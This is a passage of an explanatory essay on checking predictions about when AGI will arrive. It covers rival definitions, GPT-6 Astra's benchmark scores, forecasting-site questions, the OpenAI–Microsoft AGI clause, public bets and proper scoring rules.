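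The reply is strongest where it predicts failures that other researchers can look for. If a model's accuracy collapses when someone slightly rewrites a problem, it lacks the flexibility that the older definitions required. Those definitions give less support to the reply's argument about processes. Marcus and his co-authors cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them, so Maudlin's look-up table would score as well as whatever it copied. Their economic evidence is weaker still. They quote an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years, but even a generally intelligent system might have a small effect at first if firms adopt technology as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

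### September 2026

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said that people at the company had once expected a point that everyone would agree was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the world was "into the AGI era now", and that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much AGI matters, but agrees with them that there won't be an obvious date for its arrival.

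Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web, he gave no definition. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and had an obvious interest in calling the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. TechSpot (2026) noted that Huang had already declared AGI in March, citing the success of an AI agent called OpenClaw, and had since called the milestone senseless. The headline of a Fortune story, Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, continued with a promise to explain why the market didn't care. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that such a declaration would have no practical consequences, though investors may just not have believed Huang.

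On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and it said that no empirical test is generally accepted. The proposals vary widely. Turing's imitation game requires only conversation. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", in which a machine must go into a stranger's home and make coffee. The Society also included ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed.

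Astra's scores were just as varied. AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported results of 97.6 per cent on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Researchers had not tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities proposed as part of general intelligence, and the comparison for the imitation game relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. Specialised successes by different systems don't fulfil a prediction that one system will have all the abilities of AGI.

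Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the test conditions. It scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions, where it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while the lowest score with preserved reasoning was 96.7 per cent. ARC Prize ran both tests, but the second used features that OpenAI had designed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes that set-up as OpenAI's.

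Either score could be the relevant one. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra fell well short of that. But human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the more generous conditions are arguably the fairer comparison. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Under the generous conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

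ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and represent only a small part of what people learn. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made the same point to Information Age, saying he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can.

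On 17 September, after the launch, Musser reported that three researchers put AGI at quite different times. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig had argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that later generations would regard the models of that time as the first AGI, much as people now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who helped champion the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only things he could do himself, though faster. Some definitions of AGI, however, require only that a machine match what a human can do.

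### A prediction from 2020, judged today

Suppose someone said on 1 October 2020 that AGI would arrive within ten years. The deadline is still four years away, so a checker can only ask whether the prediction has already come true.

| Definition | Has the prediction come true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Nobody has established that AI outperforms people at most valuable work |
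| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | Yes, by 2023 | The paper put ChatGPT at this level |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Not shown | A ruling needs comparisons with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not on their scores | GPT-5 earned just under 60 per cent of the marks |
| Legg and Hutter | No ruling possible | The formula has no pass mark |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, by February 2026 | They judge that models have met the first two tiers of evidence |

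On Agüera y Arcas's view, the prediction may have been true when the speaker made it, because GPT-3, a large language model, had come out four months earlier.

The checker doesn't have to give all these rows equal weight. She can work out what the speaker meant by AGI in 2020 from other things he said or wrote at the time. If he worked at OpenAI and cited the Charter, she should use the Charter's definition. She shouldn't count his prediction as true just because a paper published three years later labeled a chatbot "emerging AGI", unless he had something that modest in mind. Often this will leave her with one or two definitions. But if he never explained what he meant, later research can't establish it, and he may not have had a specific definition in mind.

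More testing could settle some of the other rows. For instance, someone could score Astra on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Astra's note-keeping would then matter, because the paper treats reliance on outside aids as a way of hiding a missing ability, while Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a system remembers things by writing them down or by changing its internal settings.

### Two replies

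Some definitions of AGI stay clear even when a system's abilities are uneven. Surveys of AI researchers often use the standard of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. A system that proves new theorems but can't reliably book a flight has not met that standard. Uneven abilities may therefore delay the date when HLMI arrives.

Under a strict definition like this, a claim that a machine has reached HLMI is easier to refute than to confirm. Walsh needs to find only one thing that an eight-year-old can do and the machine can't. To confirm the claim, judges would have to try a large sample of tasks, invite sceptics to look for failures, and accept that they might have missed one. HLMI may also not be the milestone people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society long before it matches people at everything, so a worker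 worried about her job would learn little from hearing that no machine had yet reached HLMI.

Even if people agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still disagree about when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers at RAND checked and revised, finds that differences in definition explain much but not all of the apparent disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They disagree about what will happen, which evidence can eventually settle.

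The other reply accepts that AGI is vague but denies that this always prevents a verdict. "Bald" is vague too, because no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are bald wherever one sensibly draws the line. Philosophers called supervaluationists hold that a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise. Chen and his colleagues rely on a similar idea when they contrast humans with pocket calculators. A fact-checker can likewise safely give a verdict on AGI if it holds under every serious definition. "AGI had not arrived by 1990" is true under all of them. "AGI has arrived" will be too if one system some day outperforms the best human experts at every task, including physical ones. Today neither "it has arrived" nor "it hasn't" is true under every serious definition, so the checker can only report the verdict under each one.

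This method depends on which definitions count as serious. A checker could reasonably exclude Huang's remark in March about an agent that creates a billion-dollar app, and she would have to set Legg and Hutter's formula aside or choose a passing score for it. Agüera y Arcas's definition is harder to exclude, since he is a senior AI researcher with a published argument. If she includes it, AGI arrived years ago by at least one serious definition, and she can never safely say that it hasn't. In 2036 she could still confirm a prediction of AGI by 2035 if a system had met the strictest definition on her list in time, but she could rule the prediction false only if she could justify leaving Agüera y Arcas's definition off the list.

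## The case for fixing the test and the judge in advance

If a checker waits until 2036 to choose a definition of AGI, everyone will already know which systems meet which definition, so choosing the definition will also mean choosing the verdict. People who bet on AI or run forecasting websites avoid this by writing down, before anyone knows the outcome, what has to happen, by when, and who will rule on it. Agüera y Arcas believes that AGI came with the first large language models, but his opinion won't decide a bet whose terms require something else.

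Fixing the test and the judge in advance replaces AGI with a narrower event that people can recognise, but it doesn't settle what AGI is. The judge's ruling is useful only if that event is close to what people wanted to know about.

### How a forecasting question works

Many public questions about AGI are on Metaculus, a forecasting website, or Manifold, where traders bet with play money. A question's author writes a title, some background and the resolution criteria, and sets when forecasting opens and closes. If the question asks when something will happen, each Metaculus forecaster assigns probabilities across a range of dates. The site combines these forecasts and shows the median, the date by which the community gives the event a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Once the event occurs or the deadline passes, someone compares the facts with the criteria and resolves the question.

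Small differences in wording matter. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* originally had the deadline "by 2025". Its creator changed this to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024, since a trader could have taken the shorter phrase to exclude 2025 itself. The market resolves to yes if either "Eliezer or Paul" acknowledges that an AI has succeeded, meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who had argued publicly about how fast AI would improve. Requiring only one acknowledgement prevents either man from blocking a yes on his own, but it also lets either grant one too easily.

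Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was less careful, requiring agreement by "industry experts" without saying which experts or how many. One commenter wanted to bet but refused those terms, saying that industry experts are biased.

Some questions about AGI resolve quickly because they ask about opinions. Metaculus once asked what date its top forecasters would give, as of 1 July 2022, for the first AGI. The community's median guess was 31 May 2035, and the top forecasters' date turned out to be 2 June 2030. That result shows only what those forecasters believed.

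### The "weakly general AI" question

The question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* opened on Metaculus on 18 January 2020, and about 1,700 people have made forecasts on it. The site later renamed it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The question's author, listed only as Anthony, wanted a definition more closely tied to established benchmarks. A single system has to do four things, all of which he thought a typical college-educated person could do easily.

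The first is to pass a Turing test "reliably", and the test has to be "of the type" that the Loebner Prize used for its silver medal. The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing-test contest, last held in 2019, and its silver medal was for a program that could fool the judges in text alone. No program ever won it, and nobody is running the test now. The nearest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, judges picked it only 36 per cent of the time. The people ruling on the question would have to decide whether a five-minute test is "of the type" that Loebner ran, and whether 73 per cent counts as "reliably".

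The second criterion is a score of at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. AI systems have met this criterion. On Winogrande, the question's suggested set of schemas, OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90.9 per cent for PaLM 2 two months later.

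The third requires the system to score at the 75th percentile in mathematics on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant 600 out of 800, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. But the system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Outsiders can't check this, because developers don't publish a list of their training data. A model trained in the usual way has probably seen more than that, since past papers and practice exams are common in the web text that developers use. The limit was presumably meant to rule out memorised answers. Testing the system on an exam written after its training ended would have done that without an inspection of the training data.

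The last task is to learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game rarely rewards the player, so a program that learns by trying random moves seldom finds out what works. Go-Explore, from Uber's AI laboratory, got through the first level in 2018, but it needed more than a billion frames, and 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second is only 21.6 million. It was also a specialized program that couldn't have attempted a Winograd schema. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general model might now manage the task, but there seems to be no published run under the question's conditions.

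One system has to do all of this, and it must be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays. The author wanted to exclude a collection of specialised programs joined together, but he was writing before models routinely used other software. It is unclear whether a model would qualify if it wrote a small program to play the game and then described what the program was doing. One trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market bet against it because of the video game and the "unified" rule.

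The question can resolve either when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet the criteria. A company could therefore resolve the question without having its system play *Montezuma's Revenge*, as long as people found its statement credible. The question's author and two AI experts settle any dispute by majority vote. The author chooses both experts, but the rules require him to do so in good faith.

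The official answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If the judges decide in 2028 that a system announced in September 2026 could do all four tasks, the answer will be September 2026.

### How the forecast date has moved

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the Metaculus medians for October 2022. The later figures come from copies of Metaculus pages. The right-hand column is for a stricter question about the "first general AI system".

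| Date of reading | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "first general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not recorded |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Hadshar quotes a team of forecasters who say that the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about six years closer during 2022. At some point the median reached 18 October 2025, the date that the creator of Manifold's market copied into the description. That day passed without a resolution. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median moved later by fourteen months, while AI systems were improving quickly.

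The passage of time can explain this change without any loss of confidence. In August 2025 the community put a quarter of its probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. By mid-January the first of those dates had passed, so the new median should have been the date that split the remaining 75 per cent in half. That date lies midway, in probability, between April 2027 and June 2030, or in November 2028 if the probability was spread evenly between them. Metaculus's median in June 2026 was five months earlier than that, so forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic.

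The median also depends on when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests or a developer to vouch for a system, not just on what they expect AI to be able to do. A forecaster who thinks today's models could already meet the criteria, but doubts that anyone will arrange a Loebner-style contest, should still give a date some way off.

The stricter question requires a two-hour Turing test. Participants can send text, images and audio, as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* explains. The judges actively try to expose the machine. The system must also score highly on exams in many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The last task needs a capable robot, so progress in chatbots alone will not be enough.

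Even when people accept the same kind of criteria, their dates can differ by decades. Hadshar's figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with participants including experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. One question used criteria harder than those for weakly general AI but easier than those for the stricter question. When forecasting closed, the Metaculus medians for those two were 2028 and 2040, while the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent range from 2035 to 2120. Wording can't explain a difference that large, since criteria of intermediate difficulty might be expected to produce a date between the two Metaculus medians.

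### A named person

A forecasting question can name a judge people trust instead of specifying a test. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. For 2030, the median was 1 per cent among superforecasters, 3 per cent among all experts and 9 per cent among AI specialists, though there were only five of them. For 2050, the medians were 20.5, 45.5 and 46 per cent.

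A statement by Bostrom is easy to observe, and nobody has to decide what counts as a robust Winograd test. But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as the technology. He could affirm AGI without any change in the technology if he adopted a looser definition. The tournament's results suggest that this affected the forecasts. A follow-up survey asked many of the same people about AGI, which it described as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters put the chance of that by 2070 at 13 per cent, lower than the chance they had given of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Either they expected him to accept something less, or their answers were inconsistent, as Hadshar thinks they appear to be.

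Over the tournament's months of discussion, the spread of the AI specialists' estimates on the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by about 42 per cent. There were only five specialists, so one change of mind could account for much of the increase.

The tournament's forecasters also made predictions for 2100, when Bostrom would be 127. A question that relies on one judge needs a rule for replacing him, and forecasters then have to guess the standards of a replacement they may never have heard of. Even by 2030, a judge might take a job at an AI company or decline to answer.

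### A panel, and the clause that needed one

OpenAI and Microsoft had far more at stake than any forecaster in a ruling on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) followed the wording from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, so both companies needed to know when it had arrived. The only published definition was in OpenAI's Charter.

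At first the judge was OpenAI itself. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's statement that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". The board had a duty to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a ruling that AGI had been attained would also have freed OpenAI from commercial terms with its largest partner. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the clause's definition of AGI was also vague.

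According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, the companies then agreed, in an undisclosed 2023 deal, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older wording about outperforming humans at valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

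Profit is easier to check than general intelligence. But the reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profit, and people could dispute that before any money came in. The test also measured the wrong thing. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that fell well short of AGI, or it could build AGI and earn much less because competitors built it too and prices collapsed.

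By early 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI were both talking as if no one could identify the moment AGI arrived. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for his company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. In March OpenAI wrote that it no longer regarded AGI as a sudden event and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder noted the irony that the companies' next contract still attached major consequences to a single declaration of AGI.

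Under that contract, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Less depended on the ruling than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner.

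Separating the claimant from the judge was a clear improvement. But the announcement didn't name the experts, say who would choose them or set out the test they would apply. A joint statement in February 2026 said only that the definition and the process remained the same. Outsiders could not have used the arrangement to check a timeline claim, because they would have had to predict how unnamed experts would apply an unpublished test.

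The panel never had a declaration to consider. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) published new terms under which its payments to Microsoft run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer a panel, and OpenAI has no formal obligation to announce AGI. When Brockman said in September that he believed the company had reached AGI, no one was responsible for checking his claim.

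After seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause in their contract, which depended on an event that was hard to judge, with calendar dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach the contract. The change therefore shows that the companies preferred certainty about money, but it doesn't show that a panel with published rules could not have worked.

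### The company as its own judge

On the day the companies announced the panel in October 2025, Altman also said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admitted that the company might fail completely at this. His timeline claim was better than most because it gave a month and a year for something much more limited than AGI.

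On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully.

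That figure doesn't refute the claim, because human interns need help too. Altman's announcement set a deadline but no test, so nobody had agreed how much help was too much. OpenAI decided what an intern was, chose the tasks, measured the results and announced that it had met its deadline. All of this may have been honest and accurate, but outside researchers could judge the claim themselves only if OpenAI let them set the tasks and watch the system work. The company still has until March 2028 to publish a test for the automated researcher and appoint someone else to run it.

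### Two bets

A bet needs written terms because the loser has to pay. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and a deadline at the end of 2027. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On money alone, Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks he has more than a ten in eleven chance of winning, or about 91 per cent, although he may have accepted a lower chance for the sake of publicity and charity.

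Several of the tasks are fairly concrete. One is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert. Another is to translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can verify. AI must also write legal briefs without inventing cases, write short biographies without obvious fabrications, learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and answer questions about a new novel. It must also follow the plot of a film it hasn't seen and recognize when to laugh.

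The other three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help. Even if AI does all seven of the more ordinary tasks, it must also do one of these for Brundage to win. The work needs only to be of prize calibre, so the judges don't have to wait for a real prize, which in the Nobel's case often takes decades. But the result then depends on the judges' taste, and two reasonable panels might disagree about the same screenplay.

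Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a much narrower bet in June 2022. Image generators could then draw a fox or an astronaut but often muddled a scene that contained both. Alexander thought they would soon improve, but a reader called Vitor doubted it. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best available model for ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

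Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had results from Imagen, a Google model that the public couldn't yet use, and counted three of the five scenes as correct. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Many readers thought the pictures still had mistakes and he had declared victory too soon. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI systems, asked its own staff to judge the pictures, and they agreed with the critics. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the original date. In July 2025 he published *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, after newer models had drawn the scenes and Branwen had ruled in his favour.

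The criteria were very plain, yet people looking at the same pictures still disagreed about whether the pictures met them. The written terms helped the two sides end the dispute by giving them a date to return to and a judge both had accepted before either knew whom he would favour. But the original argument was partly about whether image models understand how the parts of a scene fit together, and a correct picture of a fox in lipstick can't settle that.

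### Criteria that miss what people meant

A test can be clear and still be a poor substitute for AGI. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. If he had bet on AGI using victory over the world champion as the test, he would have had to accept that AGI arrived in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, even though Deep Blue could only play chess.

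Metaculus's four tasks may also be losing their status as a test of AGI. In 2020 the site called a system that could do them "the first AGI", but it later changed the label to "weakly general AI" without making the tasks any easier. Some people expect the site's stricter question to prove too weak as well. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve to no if its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the stricter criteria AGI. In April 2026 the market stood at 76 per cent for yes, though so little play money was at stake that the figure is weak evidence. The result also depends on how its creator feels about the system, which is the problem fixed criteria were supposed to remove.

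The opposite error is just as possible. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that does every office job better than the people who now do it. Under Metaculus's rules, it wouldn't count as weakly general AI if its training data included ten SAT exams, or as the first general AI system if it couldn't put a model car together.

Publishing a test also creates a risk that developers will train for it. Keeping the problems secret until the day of the test reduces this risk, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote them.

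These questions and bets suggest how to write better criteria. An author should include only conditions that an outsider can observe, which would have excluded the rule about SAT exams in the training data. She should find someone who has the money to run the test and has agreed to do it, and say what happens if the test is never run. Otherwise "no" may mean only that nobody tried. The judges should have no stake in the result, and the terms should name their successors. It also helps to ask both sides beforehand whether they would accept a ruling against them. If a sceptic says that a system could meet every condition and still not be AGI, the list has a fault that the author can still fix.

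No single test will suit everyone, so an author can set several, ranging from easy to very demanding, and publish a separate ruling for each. She also has to choose questions whose answers could change someone's mind, because even a clear ruling is of little use if it sways nobody on either side. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about the risks of AI and produced 75 forecasting questions designed to be informative.

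A good test of AGI would be expensive for a forecasting website, but OpenAI or Google could easily afford it. The first section used a claim about 200 occupations as an example. If the test had 20 tasks for each occupation, and three experienced workers each spent an hour on every comparison, the judging would take 12,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $1.2 million, before the cost of writing the tasks and paying people to do them for comparison.

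Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than getting forecasters to agree to terms. Marcus and Brundage agreed to terms, as did Alexander and Vitor, but Musk and Altman have not done so for their statements about AGI. If a journalist writes criteria for Musk's deadline and then finds that he missed it, he can reply that he meant something else. She can instead send him the criteria now, ask him to accept or amend them, and publish his answer.

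## The case for scoring the forecaster

Even with an agreed test and judge, a prediction about AGI in 2036 can't be checked for years, and then it provides only one result. A checker can learn more, and sooner, from the same person's other predictions. People judge a weather forecaster over many days, by whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of it. Supporters of scoring would judge people who predict AGI the same way, by checking how well their probabilities match events over many questions.

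### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so about 70 per cent of the events she puts at 70 per cent happen. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI systems write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases and hurricanes. The answer was yes for about 29 per cent of them. Someone who had answered "29 per cent" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which events to expect.

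Scoring rules also reward a forecaster for separating likely events from unlikely ones. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best known rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. On the questions that Bosse and his colleagues used, always saying 29 per cent would have earned about 0.21, and the AI model Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134. Some sources, including the textbook chapter *Scoring Rules*, add the squares for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.

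Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q, but she states p. Her expected score is

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
> = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her stated forecast does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast has a better expected score than any other forecast.

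A simpler rule that penalised her by the plain difference between her forecast and the outcome would fail this test. If she believed the chance was 80 per cent, her expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying so but only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so she should exaggerate. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.16 for an honest forecast and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives no chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic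 one.

These rules encourage honesty only in people who care about the score itself. Suppose one contestant has said 80 per cent and a second agrees with her. If he also says 80, they will tie, but if he says 81, he will win whenever the event happens, which he thinks is likely. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this problem can persist however many events a contest covers, although forecasters used to assume that it would fade in contests with many questions. A pundit whom the public will remember for one bold call has a similar reason to exaggerate.

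### What one outcome shows

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, agree on a test for AGI and a judge. On 1 January 2027, they publish their probabilities that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. A says 80 per cent and B says 20 per cent. If AGI arrives in time, A's Brier score is 0.04 and B's is 0.64. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed.

The result isn't decisive, even though the loser's score is sixteen times the winner's. A gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving and B gave it 20 per cent, so its arrival would be evidence for A by 4 to 1. B could still have had the better probability, because events with a one in five chance happen often. A reader who had trusted them equally should now think it 80 per cent likely that A had the better probability, while a reader who had favoured B by 9 to 1 should still favour B by 9 to 4.

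Logarithmic scores are less misleading here. A would score 0.22 and B 1.61. The gap of 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, which means the outcome favours A by 4 to 1. Strong evidence needs more questions. If A and B disagreed by as much on five unrelated questions and A came out ahead on all of them, the evidence would favour her by 1,024 to 1.

### What waiting shows

The years before the deadline also provide evidence, though slowly. Suppose that A and B each think that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. A's forecast of 80 per cent over ten years then implies a chance of about 15 per cent in each such year, and B's forecast of 20 per cent implies about 2 per cent. The probability of t years without AGI is 0.2 to the power t/10 under A's forecast and 0.8 to the same power under B's, so t such years favour B by a factor of 4 to the power t/10.

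| Date, if AGI has not arrived | Chance A gave of getting this far without it | Chance B gave | Evidence for B | A's chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 100% | 100% | none | 80% | 20% |
| End of 2029 | 62% | 94% | 1.5 to 1 | 68% | 14% |
| End of 2031 | 45% | 89% | 2 to 1 | 55% | 11% |
| End of 2034 | 28% | 84% | 3 to 1 | 28% | 4% |
| End of 2036 | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 | 0% | 0% |

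After three years without AGI, A's chance for the original deadline has fallen from 80 to 68 per cent because less time is left. A reader who began with equal trust in both forecasters has a second reason to lower his estimate, because the wait is also evidence against A's yearly rate. His estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 starts at 50 per cent. By the end of 2029, he should give A's rate about 40 per cent of his trust and B's the rest, and his estimate should fall to about 36 per cent.

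Three years without AGI is still weak evidence, and it may be almost none if A expects AGI closer to 2036. Suppose she had put only five of her 80 percentage points before 2030. She would then have given a 95 per cent chance to three years without AGI, almost the same as B's 94 per cent, so the result would barely help us judge between them. A single figure for 2036 doesn't show how a forecaster spreads her probability over time, so one who wants others to check her progress should publish her probability for each year.

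A reader would learn more from the date of arrival than from a yes or no at the deadline. If yearly rates are constant, A gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and B gives it 2.2 per cent, so an arrival that year would favour A by nearly 7 to 1. An arrival in 2036, the last year, would favour A by only about 2 to 1, because A gives it a 3.5 per cent chance and B gives it 1.8 per cent.

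In January 2030, A could announce again that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving "within a decade". She would be consistent, because if the yearly rate is constant and she is certain of it, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in any ten years still to come. But her deadline would have moved to the end of 2039, and if she keeps renewing the claim, its deadline never passes. The reader who began by trusting A and B equally shouldn't adopt her forecast. Unlike A, he has treated the wait so far as evidence about the rate, so his own chance of AGI within the next ten years has dropped from 50 to 44 per cent.

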